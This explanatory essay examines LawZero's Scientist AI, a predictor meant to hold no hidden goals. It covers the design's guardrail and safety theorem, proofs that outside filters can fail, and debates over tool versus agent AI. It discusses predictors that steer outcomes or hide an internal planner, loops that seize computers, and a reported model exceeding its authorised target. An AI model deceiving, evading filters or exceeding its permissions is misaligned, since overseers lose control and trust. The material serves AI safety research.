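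This makes "would an expert say x?" and "is x true?" separate questions that can have different answers. Telling a language model to make only true statements doesn't have this effect. As Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025, some people given that instruction still lie or make mistakes, and a model that predicts text will predict their text too. The same rule is meant to deal with goals by treating a sentence such as "I don't want to be switched off" as a fact about the person who wrote it, which the predictor has to explain.

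Contextualization is also the least finished part of the design. Bengio and colleagues list what it must achieve but give no complete algorithm. They also assume that the network will learn to use "x is true" as we do, when it might instead learn a similar meaning, such as "most reliable sources would say x". They give reasons to expect the right meaning and propose tests, such as checking whether the predictor's answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations.

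### Estimating the probability of a statement

The predictor is a function $Q(y \mid x)$ that takes a statement $y$ and some context $x$ and returns a probability that $y$ is true. In the technician's case, $x$ might describe the accounting software and its error log, and $y$ might be "the fault is in the currency conversion". Training pushes $Q$ towards a particular target:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

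Here $P_0$ is the prior, which assigns a probability to every possible causal account of the world before any evidence. It is meant to be neutral, for example by favouring accounts with short descriptions. $D_n$ is the dataset of $n$ contextualized records. $P_n$ is the Bayesian posterior, the result of updating $P_0$ on $D_n$, which raises the probability of accounts that explain the evidence well and lowers that of the rest. The training objective is zero if $Q$ matches $P_n$ on every question and positive otherwise.

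A Bayesian posterior gives weight to every plausible explanation of the data, so it can reflect dangers that a single explanation would miss. Suppose two equally plausible theories fit the data equally well, and an action has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster under the first and no chance under the second. The posterior probability of disaster is 1 per cent. A network that had learned only the second theory would put the risk at zero, yet it would score as well in ordinary training as one that had learned only the first.

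Nobody can average over all possible theories, so the design includes a second learned component, the Explainer. It generates a few statements that might be relevant to the question, such as the steps of a proof sketch. $Q$ estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages the results over several sets of statements. This resembles the written reasoning of current language models, except that the system scores every step as true or false and can show the steps to a reader.

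Bengio and colleagues call this kind of predictor "honest" in a technical sense, though it can still be wrong. Its answers depend on the prior, the data and the type of model, but not on what will happen once somebody reads them.

### Training that ignores consequences

A restriction on training called consequence-invariance is supposed to keep goals out of the predictor. Nothing in the training process may reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the predictor because of the effects its answers have, would have or should have once people use them.

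Reinforcement learning deliberately rewards a model for the effects of its answers, which consequence-invariant training avoids. Suppose developers train a model on a technician's ratings, and the technician asks whether restarting a server will fix a fault. The reward depends on what the technician does and feels after reading the answer. If an exaggerated warning gets the technician to act quickly and give a high rating, training reinforces exaggeration. Under consequence-invariant training, the model would practise on faults already in the records, so the technician's later reaction could not affect its score.

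The rule forbids developers from choosing between saved versions of the predictor by seeing which one forecasts better in actual use, because a version could do well on that test by making the world easier to forecast. It also forbids training the predictor to favour harmless outcomes, since that preference would give it a stake in events. The predictor may learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but it is not rewarded when those effects are good. Developers may add later observations of what its answers caused to the dataset for a future training run, as ordinary records.

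A rule against selecting predictors for the consequences of their predictions answers the worry that Genewein and colleagues raised about oracles that manipulate their users to lower their own prediction errors, provided that developers follow it, which they may find difficult. A company that trains ten predictors and continues with the one its customers like best is selecting for consequences, even if its training code does not.

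Accuracy alone wouldn't prevent a predictor from steering outcomes. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a point moves one step left or right along a number line. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor announces, kept between 25 and 75 per cent, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor that favoured the position +10 could announce 75 per cent whenever the point was to the left of +10 and 25 per cent whenever it was to the right. This would steer the point towards +10, and all the forecasts would be accurate.

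The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses a symmetry to exclude the predictor that favours +10. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is unaffected by any exchange of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Swapping left and right on the number line is one such exchange. A predictor that shares this symmetry and pulls the point to the right at +5 must pull it equally hard to the left at −5. The predictor that favours +10 pulls to the right in both places, so it lacks the symmetry.

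Bengio and colleagues point out gaps in this protection. Steering towards 0 is unchanged when mirrored, so the symmetry allows it. The symmetry applies to the training process, but an imperfectly trained predictor can violate it by making lopsided errors. The symmetry is also hard to check from a system's answers alone, and its exact relationship to the plain-language rule is an open question.

### The guardrail calculation

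Between the predictor and the user sits a scaffold, which decides whether to release an answer. It applies a guardrail, a test of how much releasing the answer would raise the probability of some harmful event $H$ that the designers have named. The test uses log-odds. If an event has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, which mathematicians write as $\operatorname{logit} p$. The scaffold withholds the answer if

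$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{answer released}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{answer withheld}) \ge \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designers choose.

Suppose the predictor gives $H$ a probability of 0.001 if the system abstains and 0.004 if it answers. The log-odds are then about −6.91 and −5.52, a rise of 1.39. This exceeds a threshold of 1, so the user receives no answer. If answering raised the probability only to 0.002, the log-odds would rise by 0.69 and the user would receive the answer.

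A threshold of 1 means the scaffold blocks any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more. This makes the test much more sensitive to rare disasters than to likely ones. An answer that raised the probability of harm from 20 to 40 per cent would pass, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.98. The rule also compares answering with silence, so it assumes silence is the safe option. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis, and a doctor's question about a patient in an emergency would surely be one.

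Small risks can also add up. Suppose ten answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5, and each one passes. If the increases add, the probability of harm rises from 0.001 to about 0.13, and after twenty answers it is about 0.96. The design therefore has a second threshold, $A_{\text{safe}}$, for the total rise over the whole period of use. To stay within it, Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget that the scaffold uses up as it releases answers, but they leave the details to later work.

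The probabilities in this calculation come from $Q$, so the check on whether the predictor's answers are safe to release relies on the predictor's own estimates. If the predictor had a hidden goal, it could underestimate the harm from exactly the answers that served that goal. The main theorem of the 2026 paper is about how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

### What the safety theorem bounds

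Theorem 5.26 calls a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with a system that never answers. The ideal posterior $P_n$, rather than the predictor, supplies the probabilities for this judgement. The theorem then puts a ceiling on the chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step:

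$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

All the networks that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into bands by training loss, which measures how far each network is from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the ceiling would be one in a million.

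The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and its result depends mainly on the assumption that both quantities are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot, and a harm that occurs only if the predictor approves the wrong reply at 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

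Bengio and colleagues offer that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small almost entirely because it treats the errors as independent, and errors in a neural network seldom are. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery never hurts anyone might make all 10,000 mistakes for that single reason. Bengio and colleagues recognise that dangerous predictors can become far less rare if harmful errors lie in directions that are common among networks with similar loss.

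Consequence-invariance is a good reason to expect $C_{\text{bad}}$, the other half of the bound, to be modest, although it doesn't give a value. If training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause, it doesn't directly favour predictors that cause harm, and could favour them only by accident. Neither $C_{\text{bad}}$ nor $R_{\text{shell}}$ can be calculated in practice. Researchers could show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not show that it is small.

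The argument also requires the prior and the dataset to be neutral, meaning that nobody has arranged them to make the posterior itself harmful. In addition, the ideal posterior, with its guardrail, must stay within $A_{\text{safe}}$ over the whole period of use, which designers have to check or assume for each application. Readers who doubt the claim about $C_{\text{bad}}$ can rely on the simpler result that, with unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is. This result does not guarantee safety during training or for a system that stops short of the limit.

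Bengio and colleagues' theorem addresses only the danger of a predictor with a goal nobody gave it, and they are explicit about what it leaves out. It doesn't cover honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. Since the ideal posterior sets the standard of danger, a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count. The theorem also doesn't cover people who use an honest predictor to do harm, agents built around the predictor, or several predictors that interact.

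### Turning the predictor into an agent

As Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025, anyone with access to a good predictor can build an agent from it. This takes the same kind of loop that makes a text predictor serve a goal. A program could list a thousand commands that the technician's computer might run and use $Q$ to estimate, for each one, the probability that the company's profits will double if the computer runs it. The program would then run the command with the highest probability, add the result to the context and start again. The predictor's parameters never change and it gains no stake in profits, but the whole system pursues profit as persistently as any agent would.

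When a system needs to act, for instance to search a database, the designers would put the agency in the scaffold, the program around the predictor. They see this as an advantage because an auditor could find the goal in a line of code, which is impossible with an agent whose goals are spread through billions of parameters. Switching off the program would also switch off the agency.

A goal that people can read may still have consequences they didn't expect. If taking over more computers would make success more likely, an honest predictor's estimates will reflect that, and a program that always picks the most promising action will try to take them over. Instrumental convergence therefore applies to the loop, though not to the predictor. The guardrail is meant to block such actions, but whoever writes the loop can leave it out. If developers train the predictor on the results of the loop's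 actions, they also bring back the pressure that consequence-invariance was supposed to remove.

The design therefore protects against goals that nobody chose, but dealing with the goals of the people who use the predictor still requires controlling who has access to it and what they can connect it to. Bengio made a similar point in an interview reported in January by Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). He was very convinced that AI systems without hidden goals are possible, but warned that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands.

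### How close training gets to its target

Perfect training would leave a predictor only one possible answer to each question, but no real predictor will be trained perfectly. Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that the finished network would only approximate its target. Many different networks could approximate it equally well, and one of them might contain an internal planner that answers almost every question correctly but gives misleading answers to the few that affect its goals.

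Average accuracy is a poor defence against such a network. Suppose questions about harm make up 1 per cent of the training weight, and the network gives a badly wrong answer to one in a thousand of them. Those errors make up one part in 100,000 of the training weight, which researchers could easily mistake for ordinary imprecision. The 2026 design sets a minimum weight for questions about harm, but the designers choose that minimum. Its guarantee against overconfidence applies to the typical question, so confident errors on unusual questions may survive any finite amount of training.

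The Explainer should make such a planner harder to hide. If a false reassurance must be supported by a chain of stated reasons, and the system checks each reason for consistency with its other beliefs, the deception will tend to make its predictions less accurate. Bengio and colleagues admit that this addresses only part of the problem, because a network may have internal states that can't be expressed in words. For the rest, they rely on the claim that dangerous predictors are rare.

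They reply to the general charge of imprecision that a lack of computing power makes a predictor inaccurate but doesn't give it a motive. Its errors should therefore scatter in all directions instead of adding up to a plan. This argument is persuasive about motives that come from reward during training, but it is weaker against the by-product Carlsmith described, a planner that arises because planning helps with prediction.

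### Whether the guardrail can match what it guards

Bengio expects people to build agents despite the risks, so he also wants to use Scientist AI to check the actions of other companies' agents. To do this, it has to foresee the consequences of a very capable system's plans. Bengio and colleagues say it must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so that the agent can't easily get around it. Bengio repeats this requirement in TRT World's report on LawZero's launch, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He adds that LawZero must first demonstrate its method to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

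The 2026 design would be expensive to build. It doesn't start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned by imitating people. Somebody would have to train a system from scratch, using methods that nobody has tried at this scale, and keep it as capable as agents that improve every few months. LawZero's cheaper short-term plan is to adapt an existing leading model to estimate the risk of a request. That model would keep whatever tendencies its earlier training had left, and Bengio and colleagues say that the assurances would be weaker.

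Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, attack the idea of an outside checker more directly. They study filters, which are programs that screen either the prompts going into a language model or the answers coming out of it, without access to the model's internal workings. They prove two main results:

- Some language models have harmful prompts that no filter can tell from innocent ones if it runs significantly faster than the model itself.
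- For any language model, there is another model of similar speed, and a standard of harm, such that the second model's answers are harmful by that standard but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

Both results depend on a cryptographic assumption, roughly that some puzzles take a certain amount of computing time that no shortcut can reduce. The result about prompts also assumes that innocent prompts vary widely and that the filter must let nearly all of them through, since a filter that blocked everything would be trivially safe. In the result about answers, neither the model nor the filter can consult the standard of harm directly. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make an AI safe by separating its intelligence from its judgement.

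They apply this to Scientist AI by name. If one Scientist AI proposes experiments and a stronger one checks them for danger, the stronger one may miss some dangerous proposals. They ask why the second is needed if the first is trustworthy by design, and why anyone would use an untrusted agent at all if its guardrail must be as capable as the agent.

The proofs show that models that defeat filters exist, so there can be no general guarantee that an outside filter will work on every model. They don't show that filters fail on the models companies build. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main result is contrived, but they argue that vulnerabilities in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them.

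They don't contradict the 2026 theorem, which doesn't guarantee that a guardrail catches every dangerous answer. The ideal posterior is computed with unlimited power, so no puzzle could hide anything from it. A real predictor has limited computing power, and if it can't distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, it has to give both roughly the same probability of harm. The guardrail will then be unsafe if its threshold releases them all, and not useful if it withholds them all.

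The practical answer to why anyone would use the untrusted agent is that companies are already building such agents, and a guardrail is meant for that situation. But a developer who could choose freely, and who had a trustworthy predictor as capable as the best agent, would have little reason to take the agent's risks unless the agent could do things the predictor couldn't.

Ball and colleagues also infer that judging harm sometimes requires agency, because the only way to learn what an action does may be to carry it out. Someone would then have to act, but a person or a simple program could run the test and record the result for the predictor. Testing for the disasters that most concern Bengio would risk causing the harm the test was meant to help prevent.

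### What LawZero has built

LawZero began in June 2025 with more than a dozen researchers. TRT World put its funding at $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives $40 million from philanthropic backers. Its main technical publication on the design since then is the July 2026 paper. The accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the paper as a mathematical argument that holds under clearly stated conditions. The paper contains no experiments. It leaves it to future work to test contextualization, the assumptions about meaning and the rarity of dangerous predictors, and to find an efficient way to approximate the posterior.

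Some parts of Scientist AI have already been built on a small scale. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues cited earlier work in which neural networks learned to generate causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability. Those theories were short and confined to single domains, and the networks were far smaller than leading AI models. As an intermediate experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest further training an existing language model with the Scientist AI objective on contextualized data, then comparing its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models. Researchers were still building Scientist AI in late 2026, according to Be Giant.

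## What a system loses when it cannot act

Scientist AI can work as a guardrail only if a system that just predicts can keep up with the agents it checks. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such a system will fall behind. He claims that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose its own data, computations and experiments, and that agents are worth more to their owners because people slow down any process that has to wait for them. If the first claim is right, a confined system will be less capable. The second could be right even if confinement did not reduce capability, since it concerns what companies will pay for.

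### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool, so it does at least as well as a tool and does better where acting helps. This holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time to benefit from exploring. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it doesn't establish how large the gap is or what closing it would take. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, can need far more computing power to train, and use some of their data to learn how to use their extra freedom.

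A system that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them than one that only receives results. Suppose a drug is harmless below some dose and toxic above it, and the threshold could lie anywhere between 0 and 100 milligrams. A system that receives test results for randomly chosen doses needs roughly $1/\varepsilon$ of them to locate the threshold to within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the range. A system that picks each dose can halve the remaining range every time by testing its middle, so it needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ tests. Finding the threshold to within a tenth of a milligram takes about a thousand tests with random doses and ten with chosen doses. Gwern cites this improvement as a known result for a toy problem, and it assumes that every test result is correct.

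A confined system could still choose the next dose and have a laboratory worker run the test, much as Karnofsky's tool would report what further data would help. It would need the same ten tests and lose only the time it spends waiting for the worker.

Gwern finds useful choices at every level of an AI system, from the inside of a single calculation to experiments in the world. They differ a great deal in what they require from outside the model:

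| What the system chooses | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look, and how long to compute | Spending more computation on the ambiguous part of an image | Nothing outside the model |
| What to train on | Picking cat photos from a collection that is mostly dogs | A stored dataset |
| How to design a network | Searching over numbers of layers and learning rates | Computing power |
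| What to look up | Querying a database or the web | Permission to read |
| What to try | Playing games against itself, or moving a robot arm | A simulator, or the physical world |

Only some examples in the last row need effectors in the outside world. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, first learned to predict human moves, which made it as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman. All of this happened inside a computer programmed with the rules of Go. A robot arm is different because nobody can write down exactly how every object will slip or bend. Gwern points out that a dataset of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system could learn nothing about gripping from it. The system has to try its best guess, see what happens and try a better one.

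His first claim is therefore strongest for a kind of agency that people can allow inside a sealed machine. It weakens the case for containment only when the system needs to discover something that neither its files nor a simulator contains.

### The same model with different access

Developers now publish enough scores to compare the same model under different conditions. The largest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and reach it. The score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people.

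ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how OpenAI's leading model performed with two scaffolds, which benchmark designers call harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of dropping them. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent for $26,098 with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent for $17,332 with the adapter. Its best score with the adapter was 99.9 per cent, at a lower effort setting.

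OpenAI had already noticed the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI switched on the same two kinds of memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With its memory restored, the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their official scores, but ARC Prize found a similar pattern in its own tests of Astra.

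The two changes gave the models access to their own earlier thoughts, but no new way to affect anything outside the game. This matters for Scientist AI, whose predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next. A scaffold would have to supply the history of a long task as context, and a poor record could hurt the predictor's performance more than a lack of effectors would.

The harness explains only part of Astra's success. Many reports compare its 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that those figures come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol. Changing only Astra's harness at maximum effort added about 36 points, and the score could hardly have risen further. TNW also noted that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort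 beat Astra with the Standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points, so in this test extra thinking didn't make up for losing the results of earlier thinking.

Adding tools can have an even larger effect, or almost none. Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026), one for Claude Opus 5 and one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, give scores for the same models with and without tools. Chartography tests how well a model reads specialised charts, such as contour maps and wind roses. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions meant to be hard even for specialists. ArXivMath takes its problems from new mathematics research papers.

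| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0% | 75.0% |
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| Chartography | Claude Mythos 5 | 36.0% | 85.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| ArXivMath | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | 91.3% |
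| ArXivMath | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% | 93.9% |

On the charts, the tools were an image-cropping program and a container, an enclosed environment where the model could run code on the picture. With these tools, the weakest of the three models scored more than twice as high as the strongest did without them. The tools gave the model a better way to examine the image, which already contained all the information, so it needed no connection to the outside world.

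For the exam questions, the tools included web search as well as code. They raised scores by four to seven points, and the models that did best without them gained the least. A more capable model may already know or be able to work out more of what it would otherwise look up, but three closely related models are weak evidence for a trend. Tools barely changed the mathematics scores. ArXivMath had 49 problems and Anthropic ran each four times, so Opus 5's half-point gain amounts to one more correct answer in 196 attempts.

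Access to more computing power can improve speed more than accuracy. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic had ten copies of a pre-release configuration of Opus 5 work together. They scored 93.6 per cent, 3.1 points above the best single copy, and finished almost six times faster than a single copy with a large text budget.

These results support a weaker version of Gwern's first claim. Models reason better when they can keep notes, run code and look things up, but much of the benefit comes from permissions that developers can grant inside an enclosed environment. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a harness that let it write code in such an environment, where it built maze solvers and models of moving guards. ARC Prize found no evidence that Astra tried to get out.

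### Limits that more thought does not remove

A benchmark is an unusual problem because somebody has already arranged for it to have an answer that a computer can check. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considered what would hold back a far more intelligent system in the rest of the world in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He listed five factors:

- The outside world has its own pace. Cells divide and animals age no faster because someone is thinking quickly about them.
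- The necessary data may not exist.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent system can predict them only a little better than we can.
- Laws, habits and people's reluctance to change hold things up.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, can't be broken.

Amodei expected intelligence to find ways round most of these obstacles in time, for instance by designing quicker experiments, though not round physical law. He imagined millions of copies of an advanced AI, each thinking 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and guessed that they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold acceleration. He also assumed that they could use nearly every interface available to someone working remotely, including the controls of laboratory equipment. His essay is an argument and contains no measurements, but even with this access,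 he optimistically forecast that science would speed up far less than thinking does.

The limit set by missing data has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that $H_1$ and $H_2$ are two theories and $D$ is everything a system has observed. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

If two theories make the observations equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observations don't change the odds between the theories. A more intelligent system will calculate these odds more accurately, but the observations still won't be evidence for one theory over the other.

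Yudkowsky drew almost the opposite lesson in his story *That Alien Message* (2008), arguing that we underestimate how much a mind could infer from very little. In the story, a civilisation of very intelligent people works out the physics of an outside universe from a slow series of flickering stars. He also claimed that a perfect reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not yet as its leading hypothesis.

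It takes at least three video frames to show a falling apple's acceleration, because each consecutive pair gives a speed and the acceleration is the change between the two speeds. The predictions of Newton's theory and general relativity for the apple differ by roughly one part in a billion. If the frames are a tenth of a second apart, the apple falls about ten centimetres farther in the second interval than in the first, and a billionth of that is about the width of an atom, which is too small for any webcam to detect. A perfect reasoner might well think of relativity after three frames, but to find out whether it was true, it would need somebody to give it other observations, such as records of Mercury's orbit.

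The claim about hypotheses still matters for containment, because people miss a great deal in data they already have. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is a small example of a system that needs less experience than we do. With the adapter and maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. The games have fixed rules and no chance events, so each observation reveals much more than it would in a hospital or a market. Even so, a confined system could need much less data than a human researcher, provided its files contain the evidence to distinguish between the possibilities.

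Chaotic systems impose another kind of limit. In a chaotic system, a small error $\delta$ in the starting measurements grows exponentially, and it reaches an unacceptable size $\Delta$ after a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of growth. Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless once they have grown a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts about 20 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend it by only another 20, and a cleverer forecaster with the same instruments can't reach even the first limit without a perfect model of the system. If the system can act, it has an alternative to prediction. Someone who can't forecast where a balloon will drift can hold on to the string.

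Physical construction is the clearest example. Even a flawless factory design produces nothing until people or machines with steel, land and electricity build the factory. Genewein and colleagues accept that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might fail to cure ageing or restore the climate. They note that the scale and type of AI systems' interfaces with the world will "matter greatly", but they leave out forecasts about robotics.

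In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people became powerful far more through tools and institutions than through changes to their brains, and they conclude that policy should concentrate on keeping AI systems from acquiring power. Their "power" is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capability, which a system might be able to expand. The limits above apply to what a very capable system could do in a given time with given access, but they don't show that its access would stay the same.

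### A laboratory trial and a study of software

The best experiment on what inexperienced people can achieve with knowledge is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices a series of practical laboratory tasks. One group could use mid-2025 language models, while the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the first group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the second (6.6 per cent).

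The trial found no sign that the models helped novices finish the work, but so few people finished that a trial of this size would usually have failed to detect even a doubling of the success rate, from five people to ten. There was slightly more evidence of a benefit on individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8 per cent of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

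The obstacle may have been practical skill, which is hard to convey in writing. If so, a better model would help only if it could watch and correct the work, or operate the equipment itself. A simpler explanation is that the models' advice wasn't good enough, and the trial can't distinguish between the two. The trial is good evidence that in 2025 there was a large gap between getting an answer and completing an experiment. Models have improved a great deal since, so we can't infer from it how large the gap is for the models of late 2026.

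Software takes fewer steps to get from answer to result, because the model's output is already the product. Even there, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated that AI tools increased coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, while releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, explains how this can happen. If a step takes up a share $p$ of the time a job needs, and that step becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

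$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

An increase of 180 per cent makes $s$ equal to 2.8. If writing code took 36 per cent of the time needed to produce a release and nothing else got faster, releases would rise by 30 per cent, as they did in the study. The other 64 per cent might be spent deciding what to build, testing it with users and agreeing to ship it. Another possible explanation is that some of the extra code was of little use.

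Under this formula, even if coding became instantaneous, releases in this example would rise by only 56 per cent, because the remaining steps would take as long as before. A more capable model could raise the limit only by taking over some of those steps, for which a confined system would often need new permissions. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect that, across the economy, any cognitive work that still requires people will become the bottleneck and the pressure to automate it will increase.

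### Fields that need few effectors

In some fields, almost all the work can be done on a computer. Mathematics is the clearest case, since a proof is text and its correctness doesn't depend on events in the world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a recent example. For more than ten years, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. A system that could only write would have lost little here, as Anthropic's scores on ArXivMath also suggest. The same is true of the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026.

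Software is nearly as favourable, as long as the system has a machine to run its code on. Genewein and colleagues mention a port of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, as well as faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to the circuits of production chips. A container with the existing code and a set of tests would be enough for much of this work. In Anthropic's test of rebuilding programs without internet access, Opus 5 passed 83 per cent of hidden tests after one session and 93 per cent after five, with each session continuing from the previous one's code.

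In biology, some of the work can be done on a computer and some needs experiments. Genewein and colleagues list systems that run tournaments between rival hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. The tournament can take place inside a computer, but nobody knows whether the winning hypothesis is right until someone gives the drug to cells, animals or patients. Even AlphaFold, the usual counterexample, learned from protein structures that laboratories had already determined by experiment.

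Restricting physical effectors therefore limits a system least in fields where its output can be used as it stands, such as computer security. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI found nearly a thousand weaknesses in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. A system could do such research in an enclosed copy of the software, and its findings would apply to every machine that runs the original. Whoever receives the findings then decides whether to use them for repairs or attacks.

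### Why companies grant access anyway

Gwern's second claim is that people will pay more for a result than for advice on how to get it. We would rather arrive without driving, he argues, than get good directions. The difference is larger when waiting for a person causes delay. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, then by Amdahl's law the firm can never more than double its speed until it removes the person.

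Gwern describes how the human share of the work shrank in chess tournaments where people and programs played as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the program and chose among its suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse. People still contributed by preparing opening moves before the game. But everybody agrees on what counts as winning in chess, so once the program played better, the human had nothing left to supply. A company that asks a system to run its advertising may have no agreed measure of success.

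*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories are trying to make AI more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. OpenAI's launch page for Astra advertises this kind of autonomy. It promises that customers can delegate tasks with more confidence, and shows the model filling in forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. When Astra has a question during a coding task, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user never replies, it makes reasonable assumptions where it can.

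A planning tool might even recommend that its user let it act. *Tools want to become agents* describes a user who asks a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI, which may be better than anyone else at carrying out the plan, so the best plan could well be to let it do so. The AI could recommend this without wanting freedom. The user can rule out such plans in advance, but must then accept a worse one.

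Narayanan and Kapoor reply that markets also reward control. A business has little use for a system that doesn't reliably do what it is asked, so they expect poorly controlled AI to be too error-prone to make commercial sense in important work. They also expect much of people's future work to be supervising AI.

Astra's launch partly supports them. OpenAI advertises the model's restraint alongside its skill. It reports that in a test with a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time when run without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra waits for the user before consequential decisions, and administrators of company accounts have to switch it on before their staff can use it. OpenAI also runs automatic checks that can pause or stop a task, and admits that these sometimes interrupt legitimate work. These are the company's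 own claims, but they show what it thinks customers want to hear. Interruptions annoy paying users, so OpenAI would be unlikely to accept them if control had no commercial or legal value.

Separating approval from access makes the two positions easier to reconcile. The need for speed gives companies a strong reason to stop approving every step, but much less reason to grant permissions the job doesn't require. A trading firm can let a program place orders in microseconds and still cap how much it may buy, because the cap has no effect until the program reaches it. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to increase autonomy faster than it increases access, except where wider access makes the product more useful, as it does for a model that fills in forms across the web.

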